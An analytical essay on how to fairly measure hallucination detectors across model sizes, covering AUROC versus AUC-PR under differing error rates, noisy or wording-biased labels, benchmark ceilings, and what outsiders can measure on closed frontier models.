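Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong answers and also flags 10% of right ones. A small model answers 1,000 questions and gets 400 wrong. The detector flags 320 of those, plus 60 of the 600 right answers. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, is 320/380, or 84%. A larger model gets 50 wrong. The detector flags 40 of those, plus 95 of the 950 right answers, so its precision is 40/135, or 30%.

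| Measure | 40% of answers wrong | 5% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers caught | 80% | 80% |
| Share of right answers flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 84% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 86% | 89.5% |
| Accuracy of a detector that flags nothing | 60% | 95% |

Accuracy, the share of answers the detector classifies correctly, is higher on the larger model because that model gives more right answers, and this detector is better at passing right answers than at catching wrong ones. Accuracy is a poor measure in any case, since a detector that never flags anything is more accurate than this one on the larger model.

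AUROC doesn't change. It compares one random wrong answer with one random right answer, so the number of each makes no difference. AUC-PR does change, because it averages precision over every level of recall (the share of errors caught). McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derived a pair of formulas that isolate the difference:

AUROC = 1 − average of F(t)

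AUC-PR = 1 − (1 − π) × average of F(t) / A(t)

Both averages run over the scores t of the wrong answers. F(t) is the share of right answers that score above t, and A(t) is the share of all answers that score above t. The error rate, π, appears only in the second formula. As errors become rare, nearly all the answers above any threshold are right, so the fraction approaches 1 and AUC-PR falls towards 0.

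How far AUC-PR falls depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.90, the AUC-PR is about 0.86 when 40% of answers are wrong and 0.46 when 5% are. Even if the detector did better on the larger model, with an AUROC of 0.95, its AUC-PR at the 5% error rate would be only 0.66.

The trend also depends on which class counts as positive. With right answers as the positive class, the AUC-PR of the detector with an AUROC of 0.90 would rise from 0.93 on the small model to 0.99 on the large one. Two researchers with the same data could therefore report opposite trends. Subtracting the chance level only partly corrects this, because the difference still varies with the error rate. With wrong answers as the positive class, this detector's AUC-PR exceeds chance by 0.33 when 60% of answers are wrong, 0.46 when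 40% are and 0.41 when 5% are.

McDermott and colleagues show that AUC-PR gives most weight to mistakes among the highest scores, which suits an operator whose reviewers can check only a few answers. It is reasonable for choosing between two detectors for one model, but not for comparing one detector across models with different error rates. Pooling the models' answers doesn't fix this. In a simulation by McDermott and colleagues with two groups, one with five times the other's rate of positive cases, selecting for AUC-PR mainly improved the ranking in the group with more positive cases and could make it worse in the other. A developer who pools answers from models of several sizes and selects the detector with the best AUC-PR may well pick the one that suits the smallest model.

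### The knowledge-graph experiment

The best-known evidence that larger models' hallucinations are harder to detect rests on AUC-PR. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024), Hron, Culp and colleagues trained models of 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch on facts from a knowledge graph. This kind of database stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as a person, "date of birth" and the date. The models were given the subject and relation and had to supply the object. An answer counted as a hallucination if it matched none of the objects listed for that subject and relation in the training data.

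With this design, the researchers knew exactly what data each model was trained on, so every hallucination they used to test detectors was a failure to recall a fact from that data. They could also label answers by looking them up, without a judge.

Hron and colleagues found that larger models and models trained for longer hallucinated less, though the best still got about 5% of the facts in its training data wrong when sampled at a temperature of 1. They trained separate detectors for each model on its own answers, five for each question. The most powerful detectors were copies of the model with all their weights retrained. Their accuracy generally rose with the size of the model, but their AUC-PR fell. Hron and colleagues recognised that accuracy was misleading, since a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate on a model that is wrong 5% of the time. They concluded from AUC-PR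 that the remaining hallucinations become harder to detect as models grow.

A lower error rate by itself raises accuracy and lowers AUC-PR. Hron and colleagues mistakenly write in a figure caption that AUC-PR does not depend on the proportion of hallucinations. But in their limitations section, they acknowledge that the imbalance between right and wrong answers strongly affected the detectors' performance, and that they did not adjust for it beyond reporting precision and recall.

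Another of their results supports the same explanation. They compared detectors that judge a whole answer with detectors that judge each token up to the first wrong one. The token detectors were generally more accurate but had lower AUC-PR. Errors are a smaller share of tokens than of answers, because a hallucinated answer contributes only one wrong token along with all the correct tokens before it. Higher accuracy and lower AUC-PR therefore also appear together when the error rate differs between tasks on one model, where size can't be the cause.

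The finding that hallucinations are "harder to detect" holds fully if it means that an operator who wants to catch most of them must accept more false alarms for each one caught, which matters for anyone who pays reviewers. The published results don't establish that the detector is worse at telling a hallucination from a right answer, because the AUROC could have fallen, stayed level or risen.

No new experiment would be needed to find out. Each point on a precision-recall curve gives a recall R and a precision P, and with the error rate π these determine the share of right answers flagged:

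F = R × π / (1 − π) × (1 − P) / P

With a recall of 0.80, a precision of 0.30 and an error rate of 0.05, the false positive rate F is about 0.10, as in the example above. Repeating this calculation along each model's precision-recall curve would recover that model's AUROC.

No one seems to have directly replicated the knowledge-graph experiment yet. The closest later results suggest the opposite for probes, which did better on larger models in Wu and Wei's balanced tests and in Obeso and colleagues' comparison of two Llama models. However, both studies used models trained on ordinary text, which repeats many facts in different words, while the knowledge-graph models saw each fact in a single form. This could also explain why the results differ. For now, the knowledge-graph experiment is weak evidence for the pessimistic view.

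### A few wrong labels among few errors

When answers can't be checked against a knowledge graph, a person or an automated judge has to decide which ones are wrong. Suppose a judge mislabels 3% of right answers as wrong and 3% of wrong answers as right. If a model has a 40% error rate, the judge labels 406 of its 1,000 answers as wrong, and 18 of those (4%) are actually right. If the model's error rate is 5%, the judge labels 77 as wrong, and about 28 of those (37%) are right.

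Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what this does to AUROC when the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores. Their formula simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

where a is the share of answers labelled right that are right, and b is the share of answers labelled wrong that are wrong. With perfect labels, both are 1 and the measurement is correct. Otherwise it moves towards 0.5. The table applies the formula to the judge with 3% mistakes.

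| True error rate | False share of labelled errors | Measured AUROC, true value 0.90 | Measured AUROC, perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 5% | 37% | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 75% | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Imperfect labels make the measured AUROC depend on the model's error rate, even though the true AUROC doesn't. The judge is equally good in every row, yet a perfect detector scores lower at a 5% error rate than a good one does at 40%. A real improvement can therefore look like a decline. If the true AUROC rises from 0.85 on a small model to 0.95 on a large one, and the error rate falls from 40% to 5%, the measured AUROC drops from 0.83 to 0.78.

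Label noise biases comparisons towards the pessimistic view, so it weakens the case for that view in particular. It could partly explain the drop in semantic entropy's AUROC between Obeso and colleagues' two models, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the probe's AUROC rose on the same question sets.

### Labels that depend on wording

The judge's mistakes distort results more when they are related to the detector's scores. For years, many researchers labelled answers with ROUGE, a score that measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives examples of the wrong labels this can produce. In one, a model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replied that Jane Austen wrote it and that it was published in 1813. The reference answer is "1813", so the eleven extra words lower the score to about 0.15, below the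 usual cut-off of 0.3, and the answer counts as a hallucination. In another, "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the correct "24 episodes" and counts as correct.

ROUGE therefore tends to mark long answers as wrong, and any signal that rises with length will appear to detect errors. The study tested several signals on two post-trained models of similar size, labelling the same answers with both ROUGE and a GPT-4o mini judge. These are the AUROCs on NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches.

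| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE | Llama 3.1 8B, judge | Mistral 7B, ROUGE | Mistral 7B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability (perplexity) | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Length of the answer | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

With ROUGE labels, answer length alone beats both established signals on Llama and Mistral. With the judge's labels, it does worse than both signals on Llama and beats only token probability on Mistral.

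Token probability works much better on Mistral than on Llama when the labels come from ROUGE, but much better on Llama when they come from the judge. If these had been two sizes of one family, the signal would have appeared to grow stronger with size under one set of labels and weaker under the other.

The error rate also depends on the labels. On TriviaQA, Mistral answered 29% of questions correctly by ROUGE and 65% by the judge. When the prompt included five short example answers, the scores were 54% and 70%, so much of the original gap came from the format of the answers rather than what the model knew. Models of different sizes may also differ in how closely they follow a request for a short answer, which would distort a comparison between them in the same way.

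The main result of *The Illusion of Progress* is convincing, but two of the paper's figures need care. The headline fall of 45.9% is the drop from 0.852 to 0.584 divided by the lower number. The usual calculation divides by the starting value and gives 31%. The paper also reports 96% recall for both ROUGE and the judge in a human check of 200 answers. The researchers chose these answers because the two methods disagreed about them, so the check can't show either method's overall error rate. If the methods disagreed on every answer, they also couldn't both have 96% recall, because only one of them could have caught each hallucination.

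Santilli and colleagues provide better evidence on how well labels agree with human judgment. They compared seven labelling methods across eight signals, four models and four question sets. Four people rated each of 450 answers, and the methods that agreed best with them were a large language model acting as judge and AlignScore, a small model trained to check whether two texts are consistent. The ranking of the signals changed with the labelling method. For example, answer length did well under word-overlap scores but came last under the two model-based judges.

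This problem could affect early results on semantic entropy, because Kuhn and colleagues labelled answers with a version of ROUGE. But semantic entropy was among the signals least affected by the change of labels in *The Illusion of Progress*, so its basic usefulness is not in doubt.

Model judges can also be biased. Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same model as the judge and as part of the detector could inflate the detector's score, because both may make the same mistakes. If the judge has learned the same falsehood as the model it is grading, it may mark as correct the confident errors that the detector also misses. Giving the judge a reference answer reduces this risk but does not remove it.

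### Ceilings and easy tests

AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the same percentage reduction in error raises it by less as a detector gets better. Going from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the number of misordered pairs, and so does going from 0.90 to 0.95. On a graph of AUROC, the second step is half as tall, so a steady trend seems to level off. Wu and Wei avoid this by plotting the probe error, 1 − AUROC, on a logarithmic scale, where equal percentage reductions look equal.

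A logarithmic scale magnifies the effect of label noise when a detector is nearly perfect. On a balanced test with 3% of labels wrong, a perfect detector has a measured error of 0.03. If the true error falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and then to 0.025, the measured error falls from 0.124 to 0.077 and then to 0.054. The true error halves each time, but the measured error falls by about 38% and then by about 30%, which could easily be mistaken for a plateau in the signal.

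A test can also be so easy that every model does well on it. When Wu and Wei trained probes on public safety datasets, some probes on a 7-billion-parameter model scored close to the maximum after 32 labelled examples, which left little room for a larger model to do better. In many of these datasets, the words alone are enough to predict the label.

*PARALLAX* found an extreme form of this in four of the six hallucination benchmarks it examined, where the prompt contained both the correct answer and the hallucinated one. One probe on Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96 on HaluEval, a benchmark of this type, but 0.62 when the researchers reran it on answers the model wrote freely. A small model can pick up differences in wording about as well as a large one, so a test like this could show no effect of size even if the real signal grew considerably with size.

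The same study ran a probe of Azaria and Mitchell's design on 12 post-trained models, including two sizes from each of three families. It used the same two balanced sets of answers for every model, so the error rate can't explain any difference between sizes.

| Models compared | TruthfulQA, smaller | TruthfulQA, larger | HaluBench, smaller | HaluBench, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B | 0.656 | 0.751 | 0.824 | 0.911 |
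| Qwen3 8B and 32B | 0.671 | 0.706 | 0.894 | 0.855 |
| Gemma 3 4B and 12B | 0.634 | 0.655 | 0.895 | 0.935 |

On TruthfulQA, AUROC rises with size in all three families, and it rises most where the difference in size is greatest. On HaluBench, the probe error on the larger Llama model is half that on the smaller one, but for Qwen3 the error is more than a third higher on the larger model. *PARALLAX* therefore overstates its result when it describes size as irrelevant on HaluBench. The dataset is poorly suited to revealing an effect of size, because it has only 500 answers and many of their labels can be guessed from the wording.

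A fixed set of questions can also become too easy for large models. A model that gets 99% of them right makes only ten errors per 1,000 questions, too few to measure an AUROC with any precision. And most of the answers labelled wrong may actually be correct.

### What to hold fixed in a fair comparison

A fair comparison starts with the same questions for every model, hard enough that the largest still makes a few hundred mistakes. Matching error rates by giving larger models harder questions would be unfair, because question difficulty would then vary along with model size.

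After the models have answered, researchers can give each model's test set the same proportion of errors by keeping all the wrong answers and a random sample of the right ones. Discarding right answers at random leaves the expected AUROC unchanged and makes AUC-PR comparable. If the detector needs training, the training sets should also match in total size and proportion of errors. Otherwise the detector for the larger model learns from fewer wrong answers.

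A test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers makes a detector's precision look much better than it will be in use, where wrong answers are rarer. Researchers can correct for this by recalculating precision from the shares of wrong and right answers the detector flags and the error rate the operator expects. The operator can use the result to estimate what share of flags will be false alarms, and researchers can use the AUROC to check whether the signal itself has changed.

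The same judge should label every model's answers, using the same instructions, and the answers should have a similar format. Having people recheck every answer that the judge labels wrong also helps. For the model with a 5% error rate and the judge that mislabels 3% of answers, this means rechecking 77 answers out of 1,000. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they correct the label of every right answer that the judge marked wrong, and only one or two real errors remain among the answers labelled right. The measured AUROC of the detector whose true AUROC is 0.90 then rises from 0.75 to almost exactly 0.90. Rechecking takes less work as models improve, because the judge labels fewer answers wrong.

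The mix of repeated and varying errors changes as models grow. Resampling right answers cannot correct for this, so researchers would also have to report results for each kind of error separately.

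## What has been measured on frontier models, and whether a small model can stand in

Outsiders can run only some of these tests on a closed frontier model, because its developer decides what the model returns besides text. Most of the direct evidence therefore concerns stated confidence and repeated answers, and outsiders still can't run probes on the largest closed models.

### What an outsider can obtain from a closed model

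Any customer of the main providers can get text, stated confidence and repeated samples, but not activations. Some providers used to offer token probabilities, but access has shrunk as reasoning models have become the norm.

OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove the token probability and temperature settings from any request in which the model reasons before it answers. Developers cannot turn off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so they get no token probabilities from either model, but they can turn it off in some cheaper models in the family. In a forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who ran tests reported getting the probability of each chosen token from models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. On several of these models, requesting two or more alternative tokens caused a server error. Turning off reasoning also changes what a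 researcher is testing, since a model may make different mistakes when it answers immediately.

Google announced token probabilities for Gemini on its cloud platform (Dong, 2025, in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*) but has since withdrawn them from newer models. A user asked on Google's developer forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash no longer returned them (J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The reply was that this is intended behaviour for all 3.x models, which leaves the question open for Gemini 4.

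Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's models and sends them to Claude. The interface ignores requests for token probabilities and returns exactly one answer per request. It ignores most unsupported settings without an error message, so a developer who moves a detector from another provider may not learn that token probabilities are unavailable until they are missing from the output.

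| What the detector needs | Example | Available from a closed reasoning model? |
|---|---|---|
| The text of an answer | Stated confidence | Yes |
| Repeated answers | Semantic entropy | Yes, at the full price of each answer |
| The reasoning text | SelfDoubt | Often only a summary |
| Token probabilities | Perplexity, P(True) | Usually not |
| Activations | Probe | No |

Probes are also untested on the largest open-weight models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of these models trailed the best public closed model by about three months. Anyone can download such a model and record its activations, but the probe studies stop at about 70 billion parameters, most likely because larger models need expensive hardware. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 1,000 gigabytes. Holding them requires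 thirteen 80-gigabyte graphics cards, and the computation needs additional memory. A 7-billion-parameter model fits easily on one card.

### Stated confidence on hard questions

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Karina and colleagues at OpenAI introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single correct answer. They published an early comparison of larger and smaller frontier models on these questions. GPT-4o answered 38% correctly and GPT-4o mini 9%. Two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, answered 43% and 8% correctly.

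Wei and colleagues measured confidence by asking each model to state it as a percentage, and by asking each question 100 times to see how often the model's most common answer came up. The larger models were better calibrated on both measures. All of the models overstated their confidence, but the frequency of o1-preview's most common answer was close to its accuracy. Repeated sampling therefore gave fairly well-calibrated confidence estimates even for a post-trained frontier model in 2024. The study did not report AUROC.

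Later figures for stated confidence come mostly from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported low accuracy and poor calibration in the leading models at the test's launch. Scale Labs, which runs a leaderboard for the test, computes calibration error as the root mean square of the gaps between each model's stated confidence and its accuracy, so large gaps count for more than they would in a plain average.

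The online encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's results from February 2026. The last column below, calculated from the accuracy figures, again gives the approximate error a model would have if it were always certain.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | If always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 50% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 46% | 66% |
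| GPT-5 Pro | 32% | 49% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67% | 76% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8% | 79% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6% | 83% | 94% |

Much of the most accurate models' advantage in calibration error comes from being right more often, as in the earlier comparison of base and post-trained models. Gemini's error is only four points below what it would be if the model always claimed to be certain. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro are each about twenty points below their own equivalent figures, so they did lower their confidence on some of the questions they got wrong. The three models have similar calibration errors, but an operator would probably learn far less from Gemini's stated confidence than from that of the other two.

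Overconfidence has not fallen with each release either. In April 2025, *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues) reported much lower calibration errors for those two models than for their predecessors. Ten months later, the best models in the table still had calibration errors of 46% or more.

Errors in the test's answer key probably explain some of the apparent overconfidence. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the test's makers partly replicated the finding. When a model gives the correct answer with 95% confidence and the answer key is wrong, the leaderboard counts a confident error. If that happened on a tenth of all questions, it would lower the model's measured accuracy by ten percentage points and raise its measured overconfidence by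 about as much.

A model that is poorly calibrated on this test may still rank answers well by confidence. GPT OSS 120B had a calibration error of 76% on the text-only questions, but its stated confidence ranked answers well on the easier multiple-choice sets that Pandey and colleagues used.

### Confident wrong answers and refusals

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' October 2026 test of factual recall, lets models decline to answer, so its results reflect each model's judgement of what it knows. The net score is in effect the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, with no penalty for declining. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partly right answers and refusals.

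Any two of these figures are enough to calculate the rest, as the table shows for three models. The GPT-5.5 result comes from an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which used somewhat easier questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
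| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |

Claude Fable 5.1 scores at least as high as Gemini 4 Carbon on this measure of knowledge but gives nearly five times as many wrong answers. When they lack the right answer, Gemini 4 Carbon usually declines to answer, while the other two models usually guess.

If each refusal counts as the model flagging a question it can't answer correctly, these results can be read as detection rates. Gemini 4 Carbon detects 89% of such questions and Claude Fable 5.1 detects 31%, if partly right answers count as detected. The false-alarm rate, meaning the share of questions a model declined but would have got right, is missing. A model can reach a very low hallucination rate by declining almost everything. In another earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and it is hard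 to believe that this model is the best at detecting which questions it can't answer. Gemini 4 Argon now has the lowest rate, at 4%. Its net score was not among the top three, which implies that it answered no more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

Claude Fable 5.1's many wrong answers may therefore come from a lower threshold for answering rather than a weaker signal. A tester could distinguish between these explanations by requiring the model to answer the questions it declined and grading those answers. This would give the false-alarm rate, and having the model state its confidence in every answer would also give an AUROC. Both measurements would need only the model's text output.

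When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right. The top net score is now 54, even though the testers have removed the easiest questions. The launch results also suggest that accuracy and willingness to decline questions have different causes. Grok 4, which has 3 trillion parameters according to Elon Musk, was the most accurate model, but Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis thought Grok's size might explain its accuracy, but nothing in the results suggests that size made a model more willing to decline.

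### How well the signals rank a closed model's answers

Pandey and colleagues made one of the few direct measurements of ranking on recent closed models. Besides the four open-weight models, whose stated confidence improved with size, they tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three are faster and cheaper than their developers' most capable models. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the study's three sets of multiple-choice questions.

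| Signal | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Doubt-to-checking ratio | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Length of the reasoning text | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

The performance of stated confidence varies more across these three models than across open-weight models of 4 and 120 billion parameters, where it scored between 0.65 and 0.84. It performs worse on Gemini 2.5 Flash than on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Semantic entropy performs more uniformly, but no better than on the open models, where it scored between 0.73 and 0.78.

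On the small Qwen model, semantic entropy beat stated confidence by 0.08, so a developer who had tested both there would have chosen semantic entropy. That choice would have been right for Gemini but wrong for Claude, where stated confidence led by 0.15. Each average rests on fewer than 800 questions, and these models get most of them right, so small differences mean little, but a gap of 0.15 is harder to dismiss. These results are better evidence that each model needs its own test than most studies of small models provide.

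The two signals based on the reasoning text have another weakness on closed models, because the providers supply only a summary of that text. Claude's summaries contained no expression of doubt in 53% of cases, and those answers were right 98% of the time. Gemini's summaries contained no expression of doubt in only 7 of 775 cases. A signal based on hedging words therefore depends partly on how the provider summarises, and the provider could change that without notice.

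Pandey and colleagues also rechecked every answer that showed no sign of doubt but was marked wrong against the answer key. Of 32 such answers from the three closed models, only 6 were clear errors. The rest came from faulty keys, grading mistakes or ambiguous questions. They did not recheck the answers marked right, so they may have missed some errors. Even so, counting a frontier model's confident mistakes from benchmark labels alone is likely to give a number that is far too high.

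### Features for known and unknown names

Researchers inside a company can examine its models' activations, and one of their findings matches earlier work on small models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into many features, each active on only a small share of inputs. Some features were active when the model read the name of a film, city, song or athlete it knew facts about, while others were active on names it did not know.

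Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of the model decline to answer questions about people it otherwise recognised, and strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about people who did not exist. The researchers had found both features in the base model, which suggests that post-training taught the chat model to use a signal the base model already had.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. A group of features that leads the model to decline is active by default. A familiar name activates other features, which suppress the first group and let the model answer. For example, the model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. It declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, but names a sport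 or game if the researchers artificially activate the known-name features.

The match is good evidence that small models can reveal mechanisms that larger models from other developers also have, because Google and Anthropic trained their models separately and the two research teams used different tools. It is weaker evidence that these mechanisms persist as models get larger, because Anthropic has not published Haiku's parameter count and Haiku was the smallest model in its range. Neither study shows that a detector built on these features would keep its AUROC when moved from one model to the other.

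The mechanism also responds to whether a name is familiar, which is not the same as whether the answer is true. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. The name was familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, but the model did not have the specific fact. A detector based on familiarity would have missed this error, which resembles the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues' probes often missed. If a frontier model's remaining errors mostly concern subjects it recognises, these features will miss many of them even if they work just as they do in Gemma.

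### Small models that read a large model's answers

Singh and colleagues used small open models as analyzers, which need only the text a closed model produces. Each analyzer receives a source document, a question and a finished answer. The researchers compute eighteen kinds of feature from the analyzer's internal workings. The most important is how much attention each part of the analyzer gives to the source as it processes the answer. A set of ordinary classifiers, trained on up to about 72,000 labelled examples, turns the features into a score.

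One study tested seven analyzer models on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that six models, including GPT-4, wrote from supplied documents. The analyzers included two sizes from each of three model families.

| Family | Smaller analyzer | AUROC | Larger analyzer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 0.825 | 7B | 0.834 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 0.814 | 9B | 0.836 |
| Llama 3 | 3B | 0.822 | 8B | 0.819 |

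The results suggest that neither the analyzer's family nor its size made much difference. Singh and colleagues conclude that family matters more than size, but this is not well supported, because the highest and lowest results in the table both come from the same family, Gemma. The test set has about 2,260 answers, which by a standard approximation gives each AUROC a margin of error of nearly 0.02.

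The analyzers may also be more alike than their sizes suggest, because three of the eighteen features are the same whichever analyzer is used. One is the score of a separate hallucination detector, and the other two compare the lengths and the words of the answer and the source. These shared features are probably only part of the explanation, since the attention features accounted for most of the weight in one of the classifiers.

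The paper's AUROC of 0.849 for GPT-4 would be its most relevant figure for a frontier model, but it does not measure detection on GPT-4's answers in particular. The processed data did not record which model wrote each answer, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that they divided the test set into artificial groups of 377 answers.

The analyzers' AUROCs fell to between 0.73 and 0.77 on data from outside the training collection. Between six and nine features, depending on the analyzer, reversed direction on this data. The researchers think this happened mainly because the new source documents were longer. A small reader therefore needs retesting when the documents change, even if the same model writes the answers.

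Analyzer size mattered more on MedHallu, a set of medical questions. The AUROC rose from 0.974 with the smaller Qwen analyzer to 0.990 with the larger one, and from 0.965 to 0.985 with the two Gemma analyzers. Both increases closed more than half of the gap to a perfect score of 1. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' medical knowledge. If they are right, a small analyzer is adequate when it only has to compare an answer with a document, but falls behind when the task requires knowledge that the document doesn't supply.

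### When there is no document to compare with

Tan and colleagues studied self-consistent errors that Qwen2.5 7B made on science questions. They gave a second model only the question and Qwen's answer, and trained a probe on the second model's activations. They then combined this probe's score with that of a probe on Qwen itself, and the Qwen probe alone scored 0.825.

| Second model | Its probe alone | Both probes combined |
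|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |

The small readers did almost as well as the original model's own probe, and adding them to it helped a little. The large readers did clearly better. With Qwen2.5 72B, the combination that did best on the validation data gave the original model's probe no weight.

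Part of the benefit comes from models making different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B always repeated the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6%. This may also explain why the 3-billion-parameter Llama model added more than the Qwen model of the same size, although the two were equally good alone.

Most of these comparisons, though, used readers larger than the model they checked, whereas monitoring a frontier model would call for a smaller one. The 3-billion-parameter readers were a little under half the size of the model they checked, and the others were ten times its size. An 8-billion-parameter model reading a trillion-parameter model's answers would be less than a hundredth of its size. Obeso and colleagues found only a modest loss when small readers checked larger models' long answers, but the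 largest model they checked had 70 billion parameters.

The limit is what the small model knows. Suppose a frontier model answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong. A small reader can confirm 550 of the 950 right answers and refute 5 of the 50 wrong ones. It lacks the facts to judge the other 400 right answers and 45 wrong ones, and gives them all the same middling score. The AUROC is

5/50 × 1 + 45/50 × (550/950 + ½ × 400/950) = 0.81

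The reader has mostly sorted easy questions from obscure ones, though the result looks respectable. If the operator flags only the answers it can refute, it catches 5 of the 50 errors. If it flags everything it can't confirm, it catches all 50 but also flags 400 right answers, so only one flag in nine is a real error. On questions that are all equally obscure, the reader would be almost useless. A researcher could check for this by scoring the reader on the question alone. If seeing the answer barely improves the score, the reader is detecting difficulty.

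The small reader could look up the facts instead of relying on memory. Its task would then again be to compare an answer with a document, which Singh and colleagues' small analyzers did well, but the result would depend on whether the search finds the right document.

### Moving a trained detector between models

Researchers could also train a detector on a small model's token probabilities and apply it to a large model's. Models have different vocabularies, so their probabilities can't be matched token by token. *Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2026) introduces LOS-Net, a detector that can technically be applied across models despite this. It sorts the probabilities at each position from highest to lowest and keeps only the top of the list, along with the probability and rank of the token the model generated. A network with about a million parameters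 then learns which patterns accompany wrong answers.

Without retraining, LOS-Net detected hallucinations in a new model's answers better than chance, but did not beat simple measures such as the average token probability. After further training on labelled answers from the new model, it beat the best of those measures in 15 of 18 cases, and in 16 of 18 it beat a detector trained from scratch on the new model. The largest gain was in judging whether film reviews were positive, which is quite different from detecting false facts.

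The same design did transfer unchanged on a different task. When trained to detect whether a model had seen a book excerpt during training, it beat all comparable methods in 10 of 12 transfers between models of 7 to 30 billion parameters, and did especially well between sizes of the same family. The probabilities of wrong answers seem to vary more between models than those of memorised text, which apparently look much the same.

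All of the hallucination tests used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the results depend on model size. Some detectors also need token data that closed models may not return. LOS-Net performs almost as well when it sees only the ten most likely tokens at each position (its AUROC on one dataset fell from 0.729 to 0.718), and Bar-Shalom and colleagues suggest using it this way on closed models. That would not work on GPT-6 Astra, which does not return a list of likely tokens.

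### Assessors with access from the inside

Two developers have recently given outside assessors internal access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees. In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors can publish their findings, subject to redactions, and OpenAI can also ask them to delay publication.

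The terms of their access determine whether any of them may test hallucination detectors. OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope, and access like an employee's does not necessarily include permission to record activations and train probes on them. Both developers could grant that permission without releasing any weights.

The experiment would be small by the standards of a frontier company. Wu and Wei needed fewer than a thousand labelled statements to train a useful probe on their largest model, though training one on a model's own answers might take more. If the model got 22% of hard factual questions wrong, as Claude Fable 5.1 did, about 1,500 further questions would produce the roughly 320 errors needed for a precise test. The assessors could also test semantic entropy and stated confidence on the same answers, and repeat the experiment on a smaller model from the same developer.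 They could publish the AUROCs without disclosing anything about how either model works.
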